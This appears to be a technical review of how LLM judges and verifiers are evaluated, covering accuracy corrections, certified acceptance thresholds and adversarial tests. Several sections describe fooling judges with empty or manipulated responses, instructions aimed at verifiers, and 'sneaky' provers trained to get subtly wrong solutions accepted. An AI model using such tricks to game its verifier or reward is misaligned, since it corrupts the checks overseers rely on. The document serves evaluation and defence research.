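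Even without an answer key, disagreement between verifiers puts a lower limit on how often at least one of them is wrong. If two verifiers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of argument to build an alarm that detects when at least one judge must fall below a chosen accuracy. In a small example with 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, GPT-4 and a panel of people graded so differently that they could not both be at least 50% accurate on each of the three possible grades, whatever the right grades were. The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it treats a doubtful answer key as one more judge. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because they can share a mistake.

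### Correcting a judged accuracy

People often use a verifier to estimate how accurate a proposer is, and report the share of outputs that it accepts. That share mixes correct outputs accepted with wrong ones accepted. With *p* for the proposer's accuracy, *t* for the true-accept rate and *f* for the false-accept rate,

acceptance rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

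estimated accuracy = (acceptance rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the running example, the verifier accepts 62% of outputs, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. The estimate is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60, which is the true accuracy. The raw acceptance rate was also close here, but that was luck:

| True accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The error rates are themselves estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. If *n* is the number of judged outputs, *m*₀ the number of labelled wrong ones, *m*₁ the number of labelled correct ones and *a* the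 acceptance rate, the variance is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²

The running example gives 0.60 ± 0.08 with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones (80 wrong and 120 correct). Judging a million outputs would reduce the margin only to about 0.07, because the 200 labels limit it.

That margin is almost exactly what the 200 labels would give without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected estimate is better than using the labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong outputs has to recognize each at least about 85% of the time. At 85%, the correction helps only when the proposer is right about half the time, and at 90%, it helps when the proposer's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers,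 and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

The correction divides by the difference between *t* and *f*, so it is fragile when they are close and has no solution when they are equal, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude. Too few labels can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled cases for each experimental condition and got an interval that included zero. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the labelled cases came from a separate audit, and there was no evidence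 that the error rates were the same in the cases of interest.

### Error rates borrowed from another proposer

The formula doesn't require the labelled set and the new outputs to have the same share of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share from 30% to 70% in the labelled set while it stayed near 51% in the test set, and the average bias of the correction stayed below 0.007. Under the same shifts, an estimate based on calibrated scores was off by as much as 0.14. A judge's error rates could therefore be measured once and reused for every proposer, but only if those rates are the same for every proposer.

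Doing so is valid only if *t* and *f* are the same for all of them. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 40% of a new proposer's wrong outputs instead of 20%, while the proposer's true accuracy is still 0.60. The acceptance rate is then 0.70, and correcting it with the old *f* gives 0.71, which is slightly further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more dramatic case. The proposers were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, which answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. On biology questions, the difference *t* − *f* for the Mistral judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Gemma judge showed a similar gap, at 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma 3 was in fact the more accurate of the two proposers:

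| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw acceptance rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Corrected with each proposer's own rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |

Sharing the error rates made Qwen look far better, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. Using separate rates avoided this mistake, but the interval for the Mistral judge ran from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to be useful for a comparison.

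Fiedler recommends measuring *t* − *f* for each proposer before using a shared correction. The biology questions would have failed this check. On mathematics questions, the differences in *t* − *f* between proposers were small enough to be noise, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points over a model it was practically tied with. Passing the check is therefore weak reassurance when two models are close.

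*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews made the same point. On labelled pairs, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 different ones. No labelled pair had two human-written comments, but the paper assumed the same rates for such pairs, and it says this assumption is untested. One alternative is to let the rates vary between groups of outputs, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does, though each group then needs information about its own rates.

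### How many labels can a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the acceptance rate by labeling a random sample of the new outputs and measuring how far the judge's acceptance rate is from the true accuracy on that sample. Suppose a judge accepts 62% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 64%, but people find that only 61% are correct. The judge's acceptance rate is 3 points too high on the sample, so the estimated accuracy is 62 − 3 = 59%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight if they are only weakly correlated with the true labels.

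For the running example, with 200 randomly chosen labels and as many judged outputs as anyone wants, the three methods have these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | ± 0.068 |
| Correction with *t* and *f* | ± 0.068 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 0.048 |

The older formula, which uses *t* and *f*, ignores how many of the labelled outputs are correct, whereas prediction-powered inference uses that number. Using it helps if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, but causes bias if they come from somewhere else, so Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ with labels for each proposer correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated Gemma's lead at about 0.14 instead of 0.048.

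There is a limit to what such methods can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator can make each label worth more than

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. This holds for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, and applies however many outputs the judge reads. In the running example *ρ*² is about 0.5, so 200 labels are worth at most 400.

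Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the proposer's answers, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at most double the value of each label. The gain is often smaller. With the same *t* and *f* but a proposer that is right 90% of the time, the judge is right on 89% of outputs and multiplies the value of each label by only 1.45. Among 1,000 outputs, this judge rejects 170, of which 90 are correct, so a rejection is more likely to be the judge's mistake than the proposer's.

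Dorner and colleagues checked this on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of a label stayed below two except when the flagship models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. These models are old now, but the theorem depends on how a judge's errors compare with a proposer's, which newer models don't change if both improve together.

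Under the theorem, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10 if a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the proposer. A judge may be that much more accurate when checking is much easier than solving or when there is plenty of data for training a specialized verifier.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Someone deploying a verifier usually wants a guarantee about the outputs it accepts, whereas an accuracy estimate describes the proposer as a whole. The selective error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which equals one minus precision. A typical guarantee sets a target *α* for the selective error and limits the probability of exceeding that target to *δ*. With *α* = *δ* = 0.10, the threshold chosen for accepting outputs has a selective error above 10% for at most 10% of the labelled sets that could have been drawn.

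The standard method tests several score thresholds on the labelled outputs. For each threshold, it counts the wrong outputs that score above it and calculates an upper bound on the selective error, as in the interval calculations above. It keeps the lowest threshold whose bound is below *α*, or accepts nothing if there is none. Each additional threshold adds another chance that a bound falls below the true error, so with 20 thresholds the method allows each bound a failure probability of only *δ*/20.

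Conformal selection instead compares each new output's score with the scores of outputs labelled wrong. If *k* of *n*₀ wrong outputs score at least as high as the new one, its conformal *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*n*₀ + 1). With 25 wrong outputs, a new output that scores higher than all of them has a *p*-value of 1/26, or about 0.038. A standard procedure then accepts the outputs with the lowest *p*-values, choosing the cut-off so that the expected share of errors among them stays below *α*.

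Both methods work for any verifier, however badly calibrated, and for any distribution of scores. They assume only that the labelled and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Outputs drawn independently from the same proposer, with the same mix of problems and the same sampling method, meet this condition, but switching to a new proposer or a harder set of problems generally violates it.

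### What small labelled sets can certify

These guarantees are mathematically sound, but they can be hard to obtain. Balaji tested them on seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which solved between 33% and 91% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Each model had only 67 to 158 problems for choosing a threshold. Arithmetic is easy to grade automatically, but the small samples mimic tasks where labels are scarce because each one takes an expert's time.

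The verifiers were simple statistical models that scored a trace from its features. The three main ones used the proposer's probabilities for its own words, a readable summary of how its internal states changed between steps, and the internal states themselves. The last, called a probe, gave the best results. Balaji tested the 21 pairs of seven models and three verifiers, repeating each test with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

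A certificate needs a minimum number of accepted, labelled traces even if none of them is wrong:

minimum = log(*G*/*δ*) / −log(1 − *α*), rounded up

Here *G* is the number of thresholds the method tries. With *α* = *δ* = 0.10 and *G* = 20, the minimum is 51. If the accepted traces contain half as many errors as the target allows, the minimum rises to about 195, more than any of the seven models had.

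Certification was demanding for Qwen3-8B. The model was wrong about 9% of the time, so its 74 calibration problems contained about seven errors. To certify a selective error of 9%, the verifier had to score at least 58 of the 74 traces above the threshold, with none of the errors among them. The target was odd because accepting every output would already have met it.

Conformal selection has a similar difficulty when there are few wrong outputs to calibrate on. With 25 wrong outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, so at *α* = 0.10 the procedure has to accept at least 38.5% of the new outputs or none. A more accurate proposer makes the problem worse because it produces fewer wrong outputs. When the target was set at the proposer's own error rate, the method accepted nothing in 74% of the tests on average.

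Balaji's remedy, FS-floor, uses the training problems to fix its thresholds in advance, then tests them from strict to lenient until one fails. Each test can use all of *δ*, because FS-floor can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has a probability of at most *δ*. The standard method takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and must divide *δ* among them. FS-floor also skips thresholds so strict that too few traces would score above them to certify anything. Testing in a fixed order is an established technique, and Balaji's contribution is a workable choice of where to start.

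The averages across the 21 pairs were as follows. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, counted as zero when there is no certificate.

| Target for selective error | Standard: certificate issued | Standard: coverage | FS-floor: certificate issued | FS-floor: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's error rate | 33% | 21% | 50% | 39% |
| Three-quarters of it | 10% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Half of it | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

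FS-floor had higher coverage for every pair at every target, but a target selective error a quarter below the proposer's own error rate still usually produced no certificate.

The tolerance *δ* applies to all attempts, including those that issue no certificate and so can't fail. If a method issues a certificate with probability *P*, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can therefore be as high as *δ*/*P*. With *δ* = 0.10 and certificates issued in 5% of attempts, every certificate could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

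Balaji simulated this with known error rates. In one setting with 78 problems, the standard method issued a certificate in 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In the wrong ones, the selective error typically exceeded the target by only about a tenth. Users see only the certificates that are issued, so a report should give the issue rate alongside the coverage.

Better verifiers need far fewer problems to cover the same share of outputs. In simulations where the proposer was wrong 16% of the time and the target error rate was three-quarters of that, about 200 problems were usually enough to get a certificate with a verifier whose AUROC was 0.76, and about 500 were usually enough to cover half the outputs. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to cover half. The verifiers in the main tests mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a strong LLM judge could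 do better than the results in the table. However, the minimum number of traces is the same for any verifier.

Balaji also tested the method without exchangeability, by applying thresholds set on the arithmetic problems to the same proposers' answers on science, common-sense and logic questions, in 72 combinations. The selective error exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the proposer's error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the other 27. It was typically 94% of the proposer's error rate on the new task, so using the verifier was barely better than accepting every answer.

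Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples also violates the assumption behind the guarantee. With 32 samples per problem, the selective error rose to 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four pairs that issued enough certificates to measure. Calibrating on traces selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but coverage fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main pairs.

### Guarantees for judges that abstain and verifiers that keep learning

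Abstention is useful for more than deciding which answers to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2024) lets judges abstain when their confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can bias an evaluation if abstention is related to how well the evaluated model performs. Suppose a proposer gets 90% of 500 easy problems right and 30% of 500 hard ones, so its accuracy is 60%. A judge that makes no mistakes but abstains on 400 of the hard problems, chosen at random, will report an accuracy of about 80%. This bias isn't a problem when the guarantee covers only the outputs that the judge accepts.

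Learning theory offers guarantees about a whole class of possible verifiers. Balcan and colleagues summarize a 2025 result that assumes problems and traces come from a fixed distribution and some verifier in the class always agrees with an expert. Under these assumptions, the number of labelled traces needed to learn to locate the first error grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible it is. Learning a verifier that never accepts a wrong trace can take far more traces, because the number needed can grow with the number of verifiers in the class. That number can be much larger than the VC dimension, which is at most 19 for a class of a million verifiers.

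Ruling out every false acceptance can require many false rejections. Suppose exactly one of a million kinds of reasoning step is invalid, and a learner isn't told which. If it may never accept an invalid step, it has to reject each new kind until an expert approves it, which could mean 999,999 false rejections. A learner allowed one mistake can accept everything until the invalid kind appears. That mistake identifies the invalid kind, so the learner never has to reject a valid step.

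Balcan and colleagues (2026) do not assume that traces come from a fixed distribution. Traces can arrive in any order and can depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts, so they need not be exchangeable. The paper characterizes exactly how few total mistakes the learner can make while staying within a set limit on false acceptances. An expert must identify the first faulty step as the traces come in, and some verifier in the class must still agree with the expert every time. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes over the verifier's lifetime, but unlike a certificate, it gives no error rate for the outputs accepted at a particular threshold.

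## How are verifiers tested on adversarial traces?

A false-accept rate measured on held-out traces averages over the mistakes a proposer happens to make. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary wrong outputs but 95% of one rare kind, which makes up 1% of all wrong outputs. Its overall false-accept rate is 5.9%, and a test with 100 wrong traces has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind. But if a proposer made only that kind of mistake, the verifier would accept 95% of its wrong outputs.

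*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 94.3% of the items in VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that see a reference answer. However, it also reports that the model accepted 66.8% of responses that contained no answer.

An average over adversarial traces can also hide a verifier's weakness to one type of alteration. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs consisting of a good response and one altered to exploit the scoring. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

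*Odds Law* (2026) defines the adversarial false-accept rate as the highest acceptance probability that any source of wrong answers could reach. Sound rules limit this rate for a proof checker, whoever writes the proof. If a learned verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, accepting even one wrong answer to a problem makes its rate on that problem 100%, because a proposer could submit that answer every time. In practice, what matters is how hard such answers are to find, and adversarial test sets differ mainly in how much effort went into finding them.

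### Responses with no content

The easiest set to build contains responses that make no attempt at the problem. Zhao and colleagues used ten, all of them blank, punctuation, or stock phrases that normally come before a solution. Each judge saw the problem, the reference answer and the response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. These are the results across five benchmarks:

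| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-accept rate, no content | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its false-accept rate. Excluding Qwen2.5-7B, the judges score within about three points of each other on VerifyBench, but their false-accept rates range from 6% to 81%. The rate also varies by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses to general questions and 28.2% of those to AIME competition problems.

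None of these judges dates from 2026, so we can't assume the table describes current models. The closest evidence for current models is that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had high false-accept rates on the *FREA* chemistry benchmark, but judging candidate reactions is harder than rejecting empty text.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. When Zhao and colleagues removed the problem from the prompt, leaving only the reference answer and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. One possible explanation is that the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. On open-ended reasoning questions, the same change only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a vote among five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's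 average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of manipulation, including gibberish, text claiming that the answer is correct, and instructions aimed at the verifier. It compared generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before a verdict, with discriminative ones, which output the verdict directly. The highest acceptance rate for manipulated answers among the generative verifiers was 77.9%, from a small mathematics model. The two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify series, accepted at most 1.1% of manipulated answers on any of six representative kinds of manipulation.

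They suggest that an attacker can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes, whereas a discriminative verifier writes none. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B did badly in Zhao and colleagues' main test without writing any reasoning. xVerify was also trained on labelled verdicts, as was another verifier, discussed below, that had a low rate in Zhao and colleagues' tests. That training may matter more than the output format.

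Training a verifier for accuracy can make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter generative model for verification. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true-accept rate from 0.49 to 0.62. But its false-accept rate also rose on five of the six representative manipulations, in one case from 21.7% to 35.0%.

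In this study, Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the manipulated responses, compared with 66.8% in the other study. The two studies used different manipulations and different prompts. The prompts could account for much of the gap, because removing the problem from the prompt changed the results so much. An acceptance rate on manipulated responses therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

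### Correct solutions with one thing changed

A simple test is to give the judge an empty response, which it should reject if it reads the response. A harder test makes a small change that breaks a real trace but leaves most of the text sound. The person who made the change knows where the fault is, so no one has to search for it.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this for two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each. They had GPT-4o make edits to existing traces or to the problems they answered, then measured the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1:

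| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Rephrase the trace, keeping its meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |

A good verifier would show large drops in the first three rows and almost none in the last. Both models fall short, especially when the trace answers a different problem. The paper says Skywork reliably catches that mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the averages slightly favor Qwen.

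The second row is harder to interpret. The paper's example adds an unjustified assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which might not affect the answer. Skywork's score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so a small drop may be reasonable. Qwen's score is the score of the worst step, so one bad assumption can lower it.

The last row suggests that wording does not affect either model's scores, but this holds only for ordinary traces. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a proposer to get high scores from a smaller Skywork model (the next section covers such training). The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the trained proposer's solutions lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The fixed set of edits had not revealed this effect, although those edits were tested on the larger Skywork model.

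Corrupted solutions can also make a verifier look better than it is. The 2.0% false-accept rate for AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model from the first section, was measured on such solutions. Gupta and Joshi take that figure from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which estimates a verifier's error rates to correct the rewards it gives during training. The correction assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response to a given problem. If a proposer's mistakes are subtler than the synthetic ones, the verifier will accept them more than 2.0% of the time.

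The tradeoff for AceMath-7B-RM's low rate was that it also rejected many correct responses. A verifier that rejected everything would score perfectly on a set of only wrong traces, so an adversarial set also needs correct ones. The unedited originals are a natural choice because they differ from the corrupted versions only in lacking the fault.

### Fluent wrong solutions

Corruptions made by a program or a prompt tend to follow a pattern. An expert can instead write a complete solution containing an error that would tempt a knowledgeable reader. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Some of the flaws are mistakes that models made and experts identified, and others are deliberate. One of its datasets pairs 191 correct solutions to graduate-level science questions with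 191 flawed ones written by experts.

Each model had to judge whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify what was wrong with it. The newest models tested were from mid-2025, and OpenAI's o3 usually performed best. On the science questions, the best F1 score for telling correct solutions from flawed ones was 0.80. F1 combines precision with the true-accept rate. With equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.67, and a score of 0.80 could mean accepting 80% of correct solutions and 20% of flawed ones, or accepting every correct solution and half of the flawed ones. To distinguish these two verifiers, a reader needs the separate acceptance rates for correct and flawed solutions.

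A verifier can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When o3 could also see the correct solution, it identified the first error in 79%, which suggests that models miss some errors they can recognize. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether these solutions were flawed but worse at naming the flaw.

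The hardest set consisted of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but give a wrong explanation. The best model found the flaw 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts. Low agreement between the experts suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous, so the figure probably understates the models' ability.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their expert-written flaws may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. An expert writes flaws that look plausible to another expert, and a particular verifier isn't necessarily likely to accept the same ones.

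### Solutions from a proposer trained to convince

The most demanding tests train a proposer to fool the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced this idea. It trains a verifier to solve yes-or-no problems using messages from a prover, which is trained to make the verifier accept a particular answer, whether or not it is right. The verifier can rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

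Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied this to grade-school arithmetic using models from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained a verifier from the same starting point on labelled solutions, half correct and half wrong, from the original proposer and the proposers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a proposer to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

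The sneaky solutions then became training data for the next verifier. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation.

Robustness was measured as the number of training steps a new sneaky proposer needed before its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful proposer's correct ones. This is more informative than a false-accept rate at one arbitrary point because it measures the attacker's effort directly. The number generally rose over the five rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the proposer's pretraining compute. Some attacks still succeeded against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the last round.

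A verifier as large as the proposer didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a proposer can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Their explanation may also apply to model families, but all of their verifiers came from the proposer's family, so they compared only sizes.

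After this training, the helpful proposer solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for one trained only for correct answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They instead train one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. The sneaky model needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but this is only modest evidence of robustness because it comes from two rounds with small, old models.

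A verifier can question the prover over several rounds to catch more errors. If a wrong claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each round, regardless of earlier rounds, its chance of surviving five is at most about 3%. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that the conditions for such guarantees don't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model with fixed weights, because a verifier that doesn't know enough to spot an error may miss it in every round. The paper's good results on graduate-level science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover.

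### Does training on adversarial traces help?

An obvious remedy is to add adversarial traces to the verifier's training data, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test responses appeared among the additions. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

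| Verifier | Average false-accept rate, no content | Highest rate | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Trained on ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained with the truncated solutions added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Ordinary verification training accounts for most of the fall in the average, although the trained verifiers also used different prompts. The truncated solutions most clearly affected the worst case, and they barely reduced accuracy.

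This shows that the remedy also works on new examples of the same kind. All ten test responses and most of the added sentences lacked content, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the verifier would handle corrupted steps or fluent wrong solutions.

Training a judge on one kind of attack may protect it only partly, even against that kind. Gupta and Joshi cite *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), in which an automated search found short additions that pushed false-accept rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Training judges on these additions helped, but a new search against the retrained judges found others that still produced false-accept rates of 8.75% to 31%, which a test using only the original additions would have missed.

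Kirchner and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their later verifiers also took longer to fool when new proposers were trained with rewards other than the one used in the game. But the problems were all grade-school arithmetic, and the proposers all came from the same model family.

### How to read an adversarial rate

An adversarial false-accept rate depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort. On AIME problems, an attacker who picked at random from ten empty responses would fool Claude 4 Sonnet 28.2% of the time on average, but one who knew which response worked best would succeed 56.2% of the time. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one acceptance, and 50 give 92%. A useful report therefore includes how many attempts the attacker had, whether it could see the verifier's scores or weights, and how long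 any training lasted.

Adversarial traces also have no natural base rate. The person who builds the test decides how many to include, so a false-accept rate averaged over ordinary and adversarial traces depends on that choice and doesn't describe how the verifier will perform in use. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary wrong traces and 60% of adversarial ones. Its false-accept rate is 19% on a test with 300 ordinary wrong traces and 100 adversarial ones, but 46% if those numbers are reversed.

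With the two rates kept separate, a user can work out what would happen under different assumptions. In the running example, 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 20% of ordinary wrong outputs. Suppose it also accepts 80% of adversarial ones:

| Share of wrong outputs that are adversarial | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
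| 0% | 80 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 104 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 320 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The weakness hardly matters if the proposer rarely produces such outputs, but the verifier is nearly useless if all of the proposer's wrong outputs are of this kind.

Each kind of attack needs its own false-accept rate, but the highest of many measured rates can be high by chance. If the true rate is 10% for every kind, and a verifier is tested on 20 traces of each of 13 kinds, there is an 84% chance that at least one kind will have a measured rate of 20% or more. Testing the verifier on new traces of the kind with the highest measured rate would show whether the weakness is real.

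The final test needs kinds of attack that were not used in training or tuning. Holding out individual traces isn't enough, because a verifier trained on thousands of empty responses will probably reject another one even if it misses other kinds of attack. A developer could train on empty responses and altered numbers, and save expert-written flaws and a newly trained sneaky proposer for the final test. If the developer then changes the verifier in response to the results, those attacks become part of tuning, and the next final test needs new ones.

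## Why do measured error rates change once a proposer is selected or trained against the verifier?

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on single attempts from one proposer. In use, the verifier may judge hundreds of attempts at the same problem, or outputs from a proposer that is stronger or is rewarded in training for whatever the verifier accepts.

### Resampling until acceptance

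Precision limits what resampling can achieve, and as the first section showed, it falls when fewer samples are correct. For a verifier with a true-accept rate *t* of 0.9 and a false-accept rate *f* of 0.05, precision is 0.67 if 10% of the samples are correct and 0.15 if 1% are.

Drawing more samples doesn't raise this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system draws *N* samples and submits a random one of those accepted:

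success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one of the *N* samples. This approaches 1 as *N* grows, so success approaches precision but cannot exceed it.

| Samples | 10% correct: at least one is right | 10% correct: submitted answer is right | 1% correct: at least one is right | 1% correct: submitted answer is right |
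|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

A test on single attempts can hide this problem. Suppose the proposer gets 90% of samples right on half of the problems and 1% right on the other half. With single attempts, 94% of accepted outputs are correct, because the verifier accepts few outputs on the hard problems. If the proposer instead keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, every problem ends with an accepted answer, but only 57% of those answers are correct, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed.

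An accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if it took more attempts. In this example, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 94% of the time, but this falls to 77% on the second, 45% on the third and 17% on the fifth. This happens because a problem that takes five attempts is almost certainly a hard one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the limit on short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests of a benchmark called HumanEval, then checked them with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. When the team subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. (In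 the example above, if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth, the best limit is two attempts.)

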